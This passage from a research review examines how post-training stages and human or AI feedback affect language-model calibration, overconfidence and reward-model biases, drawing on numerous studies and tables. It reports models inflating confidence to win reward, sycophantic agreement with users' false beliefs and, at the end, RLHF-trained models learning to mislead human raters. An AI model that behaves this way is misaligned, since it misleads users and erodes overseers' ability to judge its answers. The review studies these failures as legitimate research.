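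Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined the stages of training separately in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*. They fine-tuned Meta's open base model LLaMA 7B on either Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and answers generated by an OpenAI model, or OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations written by volunteers. They then measured ECE on three tasks: predicting a word of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. This supervised fine-tuning generally made calibration worse, more so with Alpaca than with OpenAssistant. Calibration worsened further with nearly every additional epoch (a full pass through the training data).

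Zhu and colleagues next trained a reward model and ran reinforcement learning on top of the Alpaca version. Over three epochs, ECE did not rise significantly. They concluded that RLHF has little impact on the calibration of a model that has already gone through SFT.

That conclusion needs two qualifications. First, GPT-4 rather than people ranked the answers used to train the reward model. Second, to save computing power, Zhu and colleagues ran the reinforcement learning with LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. In their SFT experiments, ECE often worsened by only about 0.001 as the epochs went on with LoRA, but it worsened visibly with full fine-tuning. So the reinforcement learning may have looked harmless because LoRA limited how much the model could change.

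### Six open models, with and without the chat format

A base model continues text, while a chatbot receives questions in a chat template, which marks what the user wrote and where the assistant's reply begins. Comparing the two therefore changes the prompt as well as the model. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separated these effects by testing six open models on MMLU questions in three conditions: the base model, the post-trained model with the same plain prompt, and the post-trained model with its chat template. The paper measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to the answer's letter.

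| Model | Accuracy, base → chatbot | ECE, base model | ECE, post-trained, plain prompt | ECE, post-trained, chat format | ECE if always 100% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% → 69% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% → 79% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% → 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% → 83% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% → 58% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
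| Gemma 3 27B | 73% → 74% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Post-training raised ECE by 13 points on average and accuracy by 3.7. The chat format added nearly 3 more points to ECE and 1.1 to accuracy. The last column shows one minus the chatbot's accuracy, which is the ECE it would have if it claimed total certainty about every answer. The two Gemma chatbots have almost reached that value, the Qwen chatbots are close to it, and the Llama chatbots are about halfway to it.

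(That column assumes that ECE covers only the answer the model chose. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they scored all four options. However, they report a Brier score of 0.416 for the Gemma 3 4B chatbot, and an average over four options can't exceed about 0.35 at 58% accuracy. Their numbers fit a score of the chosen answer alone.)

A base model can have a low ECE without much self-knowledge. Zhu and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All of them scored only slightly better than chance on MMLU, yet ECE fell steadily as the models grew. A model with no knowledge of the answers can be well calibrated if it gives each of four options about 25%, because it will be right about a quarter of the time. The base models in the table do have a good deal of knowledge, but some of the calibration that post-training "damages" reflects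 low confidence in models that haven't learned how to take the test.

Asking the models about their confidence gave the same ordering. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had each model judge all four options in turn, using P(True), a stated percentage, or a phrase between "very low" and "very high". These are the averages over the six models:

| Signal | ECE, base model | ECE, post-trained, plain prompt | ECE, post-trained, chat format |
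|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Stated in words | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Stated confidence is much less well calibrated than P(True) here. This seems to contradict Tian and colleagues, but the two findings could both hold. Three of the four options in every question are wrong, so a model that was fully confident in every option it was shown would have an ECE of 0.75. Agreeing with wrong answers lowers a model's score on this test, even if it would never have given those answers itself. A user normally sees only the chatbot's confidence in the answer it picked.

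### Confidence in an answer the model thinks is its own

The stated-confidence results led Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues to run another experiment. They showed a chatbot a multiple-choice question with one of the options as the answer and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. The same answer appeared in the assistant's turn in one version, as if the chatbot had given it, and in the user's message in the other.

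The chatbots expressed more confidence in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it came from the user. The gap averaged 16 points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for confidence in words. It also appeared in mathematics problems, in questions about common misconceptions and in an open-ended version of MMLU. GPT-5.2, the only closed model tested, showed gaps of 8, 11 and 22 points. Since only one option can be right, a coherent model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. The average totals ranged from about 135% to 243% when the answers came from the user and from about 198% to 315% when they appeared as the chatbot's own, depending on the confidence measure.

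Chatbots' known tendency to flatter users by agreeing with them might have suggested the opposite result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence for it. That inference is sound up to a point when the model really did give the answer, because models tend to choose answers they rate as probable. Here, though, the researchers had supplied the answer and presented it as the model's own.

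They recommend moving the answer into the user's message before asking about confidence, which needs no retraining and brings the chatbots closer to their base models. The experiment can't establish where the bias comes from. They ran it only on finished chatbots, so the bias might come from human feedback, from SFT on thousands of confident replies, or from something already present in the base model. The wording also differed a little in the percentage version, which asked the chatbot about "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other.

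### Inflated confidence or lost information

In multiple-choice tests, most of the loss of calibration looks like inflated confidence. The best evidence comes from *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), which is mainly about abstention but also compares training stages. Moon used four fully open recipes whose developers had released one checkpoint after SFT and another after preference optimization. Each checkpoint answered 500 questions from a corrected version of MMLU, with the options in four different orders to cancel out any bias toward a particular letter. Moon measured overconfidence as the average probability of the chosen option minus accuracy.

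| Recipe | Rise in overconfidence | Fitted temperature, SFT → preference stage | Change in ECE after temperature scaling | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | +0.078 | 2.19 → 3.57 | −0.006 | −0.015 |
| Olmo 2 7B | +0.135 | 1.49 → 2.66 | −0.004 | −0.008 |
| Tülu 3 8B | +0.064 | 2.13 → 3.12 | +0.006 | −0.016 |
| SmolLM3 3B | +0.094 | 1.95 → 3.14 | −0.015 | +0.007 |

Overconfidence rose in all four recipes, by 0.093 on average, while average accuracy fell by only 0.005, with a 95% interval for the change from −0.011 to 0.002. With temperature scaling, calibration error was almost the same before and after post-training. AUROC also hardly changed, so the models' confidence still distinguished correct from incorrect answers about as well as before.

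The sharpening formula predicts this when the reward follows the starting model's preferences. Dividing the temperatures in the table shows that the preference stage sharpened probabilities by a further factor of 1.5 to 1.8. At a factor of 1.6, a 70/30 split between two answers becomes about 80/20.

Moon fixed this hypothesis before grading, along with a threshold of 0.03 for a material increase. All four recipes passed the threshold, but three of them use much the same preference data, so this is closer to two independent tests than four. The models also often put less than half of their probability on the four letters, with the rest on other ways of beginning the reply. When Moon excluded these questions, the average rise was unchanged, but only 125 of the 500 questions remained for Tülu 3.

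Post-trained models can also retain useful discrimination. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) tested five post-trained open models on seven tasks and found average AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.81 and average ECEs between 0.11 and 0.26. It included no base models for comparison, so post-training may have reduced discrimination somewhat. On four classification tasks, however, the chatbot GLM-4 9B had ECEs of 0.02 to 0.09, as good as those of many base models, which suggests that post-training doesn't have to leave a model poorly calibrated.

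Evidence for lost information comes mainly from tasks where the model writes out its answer. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) used semantic entropy, a method that samples several answers to a question, groups those with the same meaning, and treats disagreement among them as doubt. It separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51 in post-trained ones, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

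Inflation alone could produce much of this apparent conflict with Moon's result. Suppose a base model gives its favourite answer 60% on a doubtful question and 95% on an easy one. Ten samples will differ on the first question and mostly agree on the second. If training sharpens these to 97% and 99.9%, ten samples will usually agree on both. The probabilities still rank the two questions correctly, but someone who only looks at samples can no longer tell them apart. Huang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which sharpens the distribution further. A higher temperature might have recovered some of the signal.

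Long replies also make the models harder to compare. Moon tested whether the average log-probability of the answer's tokens separated right answers from wrong ones on short factual questions. Two reasoning models from the Olmo 3 family had AUROCs of 0.45 and 0.55, against 0.89 for the base model's bare answers to the same questions. These scores don't measure the same signal. A base model prompted with examples replies with little more than a name, while a chatbot puts the name in a sentence, so the average also depends on how predictable the rest of the sentence is. The samples were also small, at 100 and 200 questions. The result does show that a user of these models can't use the token probabilities of an ordinary reply to tell when the model is unsure, even if the model retains that information somewhere else.

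### Why studies blame different stages

Zhu and colleagues attributed poor calibration to SFT and largely not to reinforcement learning, but Xie and colleagues found the opposite. They took the finished Qwen3 4B chatbot and trained copies of it on the same tasks with SFT, DPO, or GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLVR. SFT cut the average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. DPO and GRPO made confidence less reliable.

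Their explanation starts from the loss function. SFT keeps the proper scoring rule used in text prediction, whereas reinforcement learning and DPO reward preferred answers without requiring accurate probabilities. This is correct but incomplete, because the SFT loss can only calibrate a model to the data it trains on. Xie and colleagues trained on the seven tasks they later tested and included examples of the model judging whether its own answers were correct, which amounts to calibration training. Zhu and colleagues trained on general instructions with fluent replies and then tested on MMLU. Those replies contained no information about how often the model would be right about law or chemistry.

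The number of training epochs also matters. Once a model has nearly memorized its examples, further epochs can raise its confidence, as Guo and colleagues suggested for image classifiers. Consistent with this, Zhu and colleagues found that after one epoch on the OpenAssistant conversations, their model was better calibrated on MMLU than the base model, but its calibration worsened in later epochs. Whether supervised fine-tuning helps or harms calibration seems to depend on the examples and how often the model sees them.

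With the Tülu 3 recipe, researchers can compare all the training stages in order. Huang and colleagues put 22,267 factual questions, many about obscure people and works, to the base model and to the versions after SFT, DPO and RLVR. They counted an answer as confident when the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The last column below shows the share of confident answers that were wrong.

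| Version | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Wrong share of confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% of questions | 0.28% | 4% |
| After SFT | 13.3% | 1.16% | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 2.79% | 12% |
| After RLVR | 24.6% | 3.83% | 13% |

Confident errors became almost 14 times as common, partly because the number of confident answers, right or wrong, grew about fourfold. Confident answers also became less reliable, as the share that were wrong more than tripled.

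SFT increased confident errors by the largest factor, multiplying them by four. DPO multiplied them by only 2.4, but it started from a higher count and so added the most errors (363, against 195 for SFT and 231 for RLVR). Moon's temperatures suggest that both SFT and preference training harmed calibration. A calibrated model needs a temperature of 1, but the SFT checkpoints already needed 1.5 to 2.2, and the preference stage raised this to between 2.7 and 3.6.

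Answer length can also distort these counts. Huang and colleagues followed a second lineage, based on Mistral 7B, in which confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT and then jumped to 655 after DPO. The SFT version had started to reply in whole sentences, and everyday words with several possible alternatives pulled the average probability below the threshold, even though the model's distribution over the first token had become much more concentrated. The apparent benefit of SFT in this lineage is therefore an artifact of the measure. In the Tülu 3 lineage, answers stayed at around three tokens throughout, so those figures are more trustworthy.

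Huang and colleagues' headline figure, that post-training multiplies confident errors by 10 to 35 across five model families, deserves less trust. Base models make so few of these errors that the ratio is unstable, and the paper's tables are inconsistent. The Llama 3.1 8B base model has 38 confident errors in one table, 23 in another and 63 in a third, all on the full set of questions. For Mistral 7B, post-training lowers accuracy in one table and raises it in another. An increase in confident errors is still credible, because the steady rise across the Tülu 3 stages is consistent with Moon's independent measurements of the preference stage.

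Their figures also suggest that the chat format explains much of the increase in confident errors after post-training. In Llama 3 8B, the base model made 18 confident errors, while the post-trained model made 637 with the chat template and 108 without it, so the template accounts for about 85% of the increase. It accounts for about two thirds in Qwen3 8B and half in Mistral 7B. The researchers conclude instead that the changed weights explain most of the problem, because even without the template, the three post-trained models made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the format accounted for only 3 of 16 points of ECE. The two results are compatible, because a slight increase in confidence can raise many answers above the 0.95 threshold while barely changing the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

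A comparison can also be distorted if the model hasn't learned the test format before post-training. Moon measured SmolLM3 just before SFT and found an accuracy of 27% on the multiple-choice questions, close to guessing. After SFT, accuracy was 56% and overconfidence had fallen by 0.13. Moon argues that SFT had mostly taught the model to reply in the expected form, and so doesn't report the result as an improvement in calibration.

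### When confidence becomes informative during reasoning

With reasoning models, researchers also have to choose when to measure confidence, a choice that doesn't arise in the multiple-choice studies. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) measured it before, during and after a model's written reasoning on mathematics problems. They trained three versions of one chatbot, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, on the same pool of problems. The SFT version learned to imitate correct solutions by a stronger model. The RLVR version was rewarded for correct final answers. The third, trained by on-policy distillation, wrote its own solutions while the stronger model corrected its probabilities token by token. They measured confidence by how strongly the model's probability was concentrated on a few next tokens.

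This confidence, measured before any reasoning, should be higher on problems the model will solve. The average AUROC over four test sets was 0.594 for the starting chatbot, 0.526 after SFT, 0.644 after distillation, and 0.320 after RLVR. A value below 0.5 means that the RLVR model tended to be more confident on the problems it would fail. Temperature scaling can't correct a reversed ranking. The signal is still informative, because someone who knew about the reversal could invert it and get an AUROC of 0.68, which is higher than the starting chatbot's.

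The models ranked differently after the reasoning. Li and colleagues had each model write many solutions, then took a majority vote among either all of them or the 10% with the highest confidence. Restricting the vote to the most confident solutions raised the RLVR model's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, but lowered the SFT model's from 59.8% to 54.4% and the distilled model's from 58.5% to 53.5%. According to their analysis, the RLVR model's confidence is not very informative at first, but becomes informative once the model has committed to an approach.

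RLVR would have seemed to destroy a model's sense of its own limits if measured only at the start, but the model would have seemed to have the best sense of the three if measured only at the end. Two of the four test sets come from a competition with 30 problems a year, so the individual figures are rough. None of the added training stages used human feedback, but the results matter here because most current chatbots go through similar training after, or mixed in with, training on human comparisons. Comparing a finished chatbot with its base model therefore includes these effects.

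### Which comparisons isolate preference training

To attribute a change to human feedback, a study would have to hold everything else fixed. Here is what the main comparisons changed, and who or what decided which answers were better:

| Comparison | What differs between the models | Source of the judgements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, base model and chatbot | All of post-training | A mixture that developers don't fully disclose | ECE up by 0.13, or 0.16 with the chat format |
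| Zhu and colleagues, before and after reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with LoRA | GPT-4 | No significant change |
| Moon, SFT and preference checkpoints | The preference stage | Often language models | Overconfidence up by 0.093 |
| Xie and colleagues, DPO on a finished chatbot | DPO | Benchmark tasks | Confidence less reliable |
| Huang and colleagues, repeated DPO on one chatbot | Number of passes through the pairs | AI feedback | ECE up from 0.28 to 0.41 |

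In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the harm from preference training depended on how long it ran. They trained a Mistral 7B chatbot with ordinary DPO on 3,000 preference pairs. After one epoch it made 1,630 confident errors, barely more than the 1,615 it made before training. By the eighth epoch it made 2,409, and its accuracy had dropped from 47.6% to 43.8%. The amount of training may be another reason why Zhu and colleagues found no effect with their restrained version, while Moon found a clear one in recipes that use far more data. However, developers don't normally make eight passes over a small dataset, and some of the harm is probably overfitting.

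Moon's comparison comes closest to testing preference training as developers practise it, but it isn't a clean experiment, and Moon calls the differences between stages observational. The preference stage adds new prompts, new answers and more training, as well as judgements of which answers are better. To separate these effects, researchers could train a second copy of each SFT model to imitate only the preferred answers, for just as long. If that copy became equally overconfident, the judgements would not be the cause.

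None of these studies isolates the effect of human judgement. Kadavath and colleagues and Tian and colleagues examined early chatbots that had learned from human raters, but they studied only the finished systems. The later studies can compare one training stage with the next, but their labels come largely or wholly from language models and answer keys. Sharpening needs only a reward that favours some answers over others, so it would be surprising if training on human labels caused none. How strong the effect is with human labels, and whether they also favour wrong answers that sound right, depends on what raters choose. Researchers could test this by training copies of one SFT model on the same pairs of answers and varying only who picks the better answer in each pair.

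## Studies of human raters and the reward models trained on them

Human raters could add to the overconfidence that sharpening causes if they tend to choose the confident answer whether or not it is right. Researchers have looked for this tendency in raters' choices, in the scores of reward models, and in the behavior of models trained on those scores. The evidence is clearest for reward models, because an experimenter can change the confidence attached to an answer without changing anything else. Raters' choices are harder to interpret, partly because confident answers are often better.

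### What raters overlook and what they mark down

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an assertive tone hides errors. They asked several chatbots for summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with an instruction to sound either authoritative or unsure. Crowdworkers who couldn't see this instruction then marked the errors in each answer. Tone might also change how many errors an answer really contains, so the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

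The crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall, and they missed more in assertive answers than in cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in answers written without any instruction about tone, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

A separate group of crowdworkers gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, and these scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed. As Hosking and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't show which causes which. The cautious answers also came from an extreme instruction to be "cautious, defensive and uncertain", as if the chatbot didn't know the topic, and a rater could fairly dislike the result. So the experiment is better evidence that tone hides errors than that raters mark down an ordinary, well-placed "probably".

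Hosking and colleagues also fitted a regression to see how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The study didn't test abstentions such as "I don't know" separately, but if raters treat that answer as a refusal, they will often score it below a fluent answer with a factual error.

*Relying on the Unreliable* searched four preference datasets, one of them synthetic according to its title, for hedges that weaken a claim ("I think it's") and phrases that strengthen it ("I'm certain it's"). Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, and strengthening phrases appeared in 2.95% of rejected texts and 2.72% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 8% less often than strengthened ones and 9% less often than plain ones. They chose plain texts 9%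 more often than strengthened ones.

The raters therefore liked plain statements best and disfavoured expressions of doubt. They didn't reward expressions of certainty, but readers tend to take a plain statement as confident anyway. These differences are small, and the comparison doesn't control for correctness. If hedged answers were wrong more often than others, raters would reject them more often even if they didn't dislike hedging.

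The same work compared three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 family. When asked to express their certainty, the base model and the supervised fine-tuned model used more weakening than strengthening phrases, while the RLHF model used more strengthening phrases. This is consistent with preference training removing hedges, but the three models may also differ in other ways.

### Whether better raters change the signal

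Instead of relying on quick judgments from paid crowdworkers, a developer can write stricter instructions, hire experts, or have someone check each claim before raters compare responses. Hosking and colleagues suggest precise instructions, worked examples and a trained group of annotators as a partial remedy, and *Relying on the Unreliable* suggests warning annotators about the bias against uncertainty. Neither paper tested its suggestion.

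Some indirect evidence suggests that such measures would matter. The researchers who checked the answers in the tone experiment caught errors that the crowdworkers had missed, so more careful checking does produce different labels. However, they knew what the study was about and describe their own labels as not strictly unbiased. Inattention can't explain much of the gap, because crowdworkers rated planted answers to a different question below the genuine answer more than 97% of the time. But they also marked these misplaced answers as less factual, although they had been instructed to judge facts independently of the request. They seem to have let their overall impression of an answer influence their judgement of its facts.

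More recent work shows that the choice of raters can change the labels a good deal. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, measured how consistently annotators answered in two datasets of human feedback. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. People may have no settled opinion about harm, and Ghafouri and colleagues think that comparisons with a clear difference in quality are probably more reliable. Consistent raters can still be inaccurate, and this kind of filtering would keep a rater who is always misled by an assertive tone.

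### How reward models score stated confidence

A reward model can exaggerate a weak preference in its training data. *Relying on the Unreliable* tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project, trained on the four datasets above. The model scored replies to questions about capital cities that introduced the answer with different phrases. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, strengthened ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 5.9 points between a plain and a hedged reply implies that raters would choose the plain one more than 99% of the time. The raters' actual preference was far weaker, but they compared texts that differed in many other ways, which dilutes the effect of any one phrase.

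In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked open models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Models trained with RLHF or DPO gave mostly high ratings, while the same models before that training used more of the scale.

To test whether the reward could be responsible, they used RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. They added an instruction explaining the confidence scale and attached a random confidence score to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). Then they compared the rewards for the same answer with a high and a low confidence score.

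The reward models consistently gave the high-confidence copy more reward, for both the better answers and the worse ones, even though the worse ones usually don't deserve high confidence. When the researchers attached low confidence to the better answer and high confidence to the worse one, the worse answer received the higher reward much more often than it had without confidence scores.

The two copies have the same words, length and facts, so only the confidence score can explain the difference in reward. A survey of existing preference data can't isolate the effect of confidence in this way, because confident and hesitant answers in such data also differ in quality. The test doesn't show what human raters would choose if they saw such scores. Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets generally contain no requests for numerical confidence, so the reward models must have generalized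 from something else, perhaps the way good answers usually sound.

### Changing the reward and leaving the rest alone

A biased reward model may not produce an overconfident chatbot, because training may stop early or other parts of the reward may matter more. Leng and colleagues therefore trained chatbots with corrected rewards using PPO (proximal policy optimization), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, and compared the results.

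Their first method, PPO-M, corrects the reward model before the chatbot is trained. The researchers took preference pairs with a large difference in quality and made a high-confidence and a low-confidence copy of each answer. They then trained the existing reward model further with the loss

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(r(y_c, \text{high}) - r(y_c, \text{low})\bigr) - \log\sigma\bigl(r(y_r, \text{low}) - r(y_r, \text{high})\bigr)$$

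where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. The first term raises the reward for high confidence in a chosen answer, and the second raises the reward for low confidence in a rejected one. Nobody has to know which answers are true, because the method uses the raters' choice as a stand-in.

The other method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model as it is and adjusts its scores during training. It removes the stated confidence $s$ (rescaled to run from 0 to 1) from the answer, gets a reward $\hat r$ for the answer alone, and compares that with a running average $\bar r$ of recent rewards. The chatbot then receives

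$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

If an answer scores one point above the average, full confidence adds a point and zero confidence takes one away. For an answer one point below the average, these effects are reversed.

Neither method is a proper scoring rule. The PPO-C reward is linear in $s$, so it favours full confidence or none, like the reward from the hypothetical raters in the theory section. PPO-M trains the reward model on high and low confidence bands but doesn't specify how confident the model should be in an answer with a 60% chance of being correct. Both methods also depend on the original preferences, so if raters chose a convincing falsehood, they reward confidence in it.

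The table shows the ECE of stated confidence when the models answered directly, averaged here over the six test sets. The third row is a control that uses the same prompts as PPO-M, a quarter of which ask for a confidence score, but keeps the uncorrected reward model.

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| PPO with confidence requests, uncorrected reward model | 0.46 | 0.41 |
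| PPO-M | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| PPO-C | 0.33 | 0.35 |

The third row and PPO-M share a starting model, algorithm and prompts, and differ only in the reward model, so the difference in calibration must come from the reward (or from chance, since each cell comes from a single kind of run). The Llama model in the third row had in effect learned to claim certainty every time. On all six tests, its ECE was within 0.012 of one minus its accuracy, the score a model would get by always giving its confidence as 10 out of 10. The Llama model trained with the corrected reward model did not do this.

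The table's results for ordinary RLHF are less clear. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse than it was after SFT, but for Llama 3 the ECE fell on four of the six direct-answer tests. Accuracy rose on all four, which lowers ECE even if the model's stated confidence stays the same. The effect was probably mild because the ordinary PPO prompts never asked for a confidence score, so the responses gave the reward model no scores to favor. Its bias toward high scores did the most harm to calibration when the training prompts asked for them.

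The corrections also improved the models' level of confidence more than their discrimination. In direct answers, the average AUROC stayed between 0.50 and 0.56 for both models under every kind of training, so a user could hardly use the stated scores to tell right answers from wrong ones. Results were somewhat better when the models reasoned before answering. On school mathematics problems, for example, the corrected reward model raised Mistral's AUROC from 0.51 to 0.60.

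An extension to DPO worked better. Leng and colleagues further trained a Mistral chatbot that had already gone through DPO, using the ordinary DPO loss plus the two confidence terms above. Average ECE on the six direct-answer tests fell from 0.40 to 0.26, and AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.61. More than half of the fall in ECE doesn't depend on the confidence terms, because ordinary DPO on the same extra data lowered ECE to 0.32. Ordinary DPO didn't improve AUROC, though, so the gain in discrimination seems to come from the new terms.

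Improving calibration did little harm to general quality. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored out of 10, the Llama model got 8.00 after ordinary PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C. This suggests that rewarding high stated confidence had added little that people want from a chatbot.

### Whether current reward models still penalize doubt

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, repeated this kind of test on five reward models. Four were at or near the top of a public ranking, and the fifth was the older OpenAssistant model that *Relying on the Unreliable* had examined.

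Researchers began some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" and left others direct. A reward model that distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong answer last. All five of the newer reward models tested still scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones significantly more often than not. When the researchers hedged the correct answer and left the wrong one direct, the models' accuracy at picking the correct one fell by 22.6% on average.

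Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the bias without retraining. Just before it outputs a score, a reward model represents the whole answer as a long list of numbers, $h$. The researchers averaged the difference in $h$ between hedged and direct versions of the same answers. This gave them a direction $p$ (scaled to length 1) that stands for hedging, and they subtracted the part of $h$ that lies along it:

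$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the whole component. The penalty for hedging shrank in all five models, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark above, stayed at 70.1%. After the change, each reward model still scored direct answers higher on questions where it had ranked the answers correctly, but scored hedged answers higher where it had ranked them wrongly. The models must already have contained some information about which questions were hard, masked by a general penalty for hedging.

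The results were more mixed when the researchers attached "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the correct answer to each question. They recorded which label got the highest reward and calculated how strongly it correlated with whether the reward model could pick out the correct answer. A correlation of 0 means the preferred label doesn't indicate whether the model could do so.

| Reward model | Unmodified | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 1.5$ |
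|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The correction doubled the correlation for two of the models. For the two based on Llama, applying it at full strength removed most of the useful signal along with the bias. A developer would have to choose $\alpha$ for each reward model using questions with known answers, and even the best correlation, 0.39, is modest.

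Fein and colleagues did not examine how much a chatbot picks up these biases during RLHF, so it is unknown whether training on the corrected scores would produce a better calibrated chatbot. Because they measured finished reward models, their results can't show whether the penalty for expressing doubt came from human raters or from machine-written preference data.

### Agreement with mistaken users

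Raters may also reward a chatbot for adopting the user's confidence. A chatbot that endorses a user's false belief may be contradicting its own knowledge. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for the habit of agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) looked for the source of sycophancy in preference data from Anthropic. The researchers described pairs of answers by features such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, then fitted a logistic regression to predict which answer people had chosen. The regression predicted 71.3% of unseen pairs correctly, close to the accuracy of a 52-billion-parameter reward model (about 72%). Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, so when the two conflict, the result depends on which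 weighs more.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) later refined this finding by scoring three preference datasets with a grader that accounts for whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the effect differed between datasets. The margin was often largest where agreement was appropriate. Pressure to agree varied with the subject and with how the developers had collected the ratings, among other things. This is some evidence that the rating procedure affects how strongly ratings favor agreement, though the datasets also differ in other ways.

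*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), works out when such preferences will produce a biased reward. The covariance formula from the theory section already shows that training makes agreement more common if agreeing answers tend to earn more. Shapira and colleagues trace this back to comparisons between one answer that endorses a false belief and one that corrects it. Let $p$ be the share of raters who prefer the endorsement in such a pair. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters exactly, the average reward for agreeing is higher than for correcting precisely when

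$$\text{average of } \log\frac{p}{1-p} \text{ over all such pairs} \;>\; 0$$

Because the formula averages log-odds rather than votes, a few lopsided comparisons can outweigh many close ones. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the endorsement in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% do in the tenth, where the error is obvious. The average is $0.9 \times 0.41 - 0.1 \times 4.60$, or about −0.09, so the reward favours correction on average. The sign of this average determines the direction of change under light optimization, but under heavy optimization a few endorsements with extremely high rewards can reverse that direction.

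The size of the effect also depends on how sure the model was to begin with. If the reward triples the odds of agreeing with a false belief, a model that would have agreed 50% of the time will agree 75% of the time, while one that would have agreed 2% of the time will agree only about 6% of the time. So the pressure to agree does most of its harm on questions where the model is already in doubt, which is where saying "I'm not sure" would be most useful.

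Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models are biased towards agreeing with the user. For each of a set of questions in which the user suggests something false, they generated 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the error. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeing answers had the higher average score and fell on the others. Human feedback can therefore reduce sycophancy on some questions while increasing it on others.

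They also conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts, as chatbot users do when they vote on replies, may favour the answer that matches their own misconception. If this untested conjecture is right, using independent raters, who would be less likely to share the misconception, would make the reward less sycophantic.

A developer could also penalise agreement with false claims. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps training from making a model more sycophantic, but it requires a reliable detector of such agreement. Fein and colleagues found that on questions the reward models could answer correctly on their own, they still favoured a user's wrong suggestion 24 to 63% of the time. Removing a single direction, which had worked for hedging, couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other trade-offs.

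### How training changes the raters' error rate

The studies so far treat the rate at which people catch errors as fixed. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured whether that rate falls when a model is trained on human approval. The researchers ran RLHF on small models and recruited people to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which.

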